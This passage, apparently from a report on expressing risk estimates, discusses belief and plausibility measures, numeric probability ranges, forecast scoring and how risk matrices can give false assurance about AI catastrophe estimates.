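Combining experts' estimates causes further problems. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities.

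Lohn considers it an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are familiar words, but their everyday meanings can mislead readers. Someone who reads that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" may well think it is almost certain, when the figure mostly reflects a lack of knowledge. An organisation that adopted these terms would have to explain them as carefully as it would "rare" or "remote".

In practice, Lohn mainly wants officials to keep asking for a probability and to add two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. These questions serve much the same purpose as a good confidence rating, and an assessor can answer them without any new mathematics. But a manager still needs a probability to decide how much to spend on protection.

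### What the numbers make possible

Numeric ranges are useful even when they don't bring assessors closer to agreement, because they show how far apart the estimates are. If one person chooses 0.01 to 0.1% and another 10 to 100%, someone will probably ask why. With words, both might have written "unlikely" and not noticed that they disagreed.

People can also check numeric forecasts later, but for rare disasters this takes far too long. Suppose someone thinks that yearly chances of 1% and 0.1% are equally plausible. After 30 years without a disaster, the 1% figure would still have about a 43% chance of being the right one, down from 50%. Organisations can instead score forecasts of nearer and more common events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, predicted how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. But it made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI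 progress, and only those for the scenario that comes true can be tested properly.

Good forecasts of near events may be of little help in judging distant ones. In the 2023 project, the sceptics and the concerned participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The best question for bringing the two sides closer was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities to act on their own. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between two typical participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

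The main danger of printed ranges is false assurance. A matrix puts a pump failure and an AI catastrophe in the same row if both are rated 0.1 to 1%. The pump's rating may come from thousands of years of combined operation, while the AI rating may be the median of five guesses that ranged from 0.01 to 20%. A manager who sees only the row will trust both equally. The organisation can prevent this by printing the assessors' range and the type of evidence next to the rating, for example "0.1 to 1% over five years; five assessors, 0.01 to 20%; no past cases". The entry is longer, but a manager can see from it that the AI rating is very uncertain.
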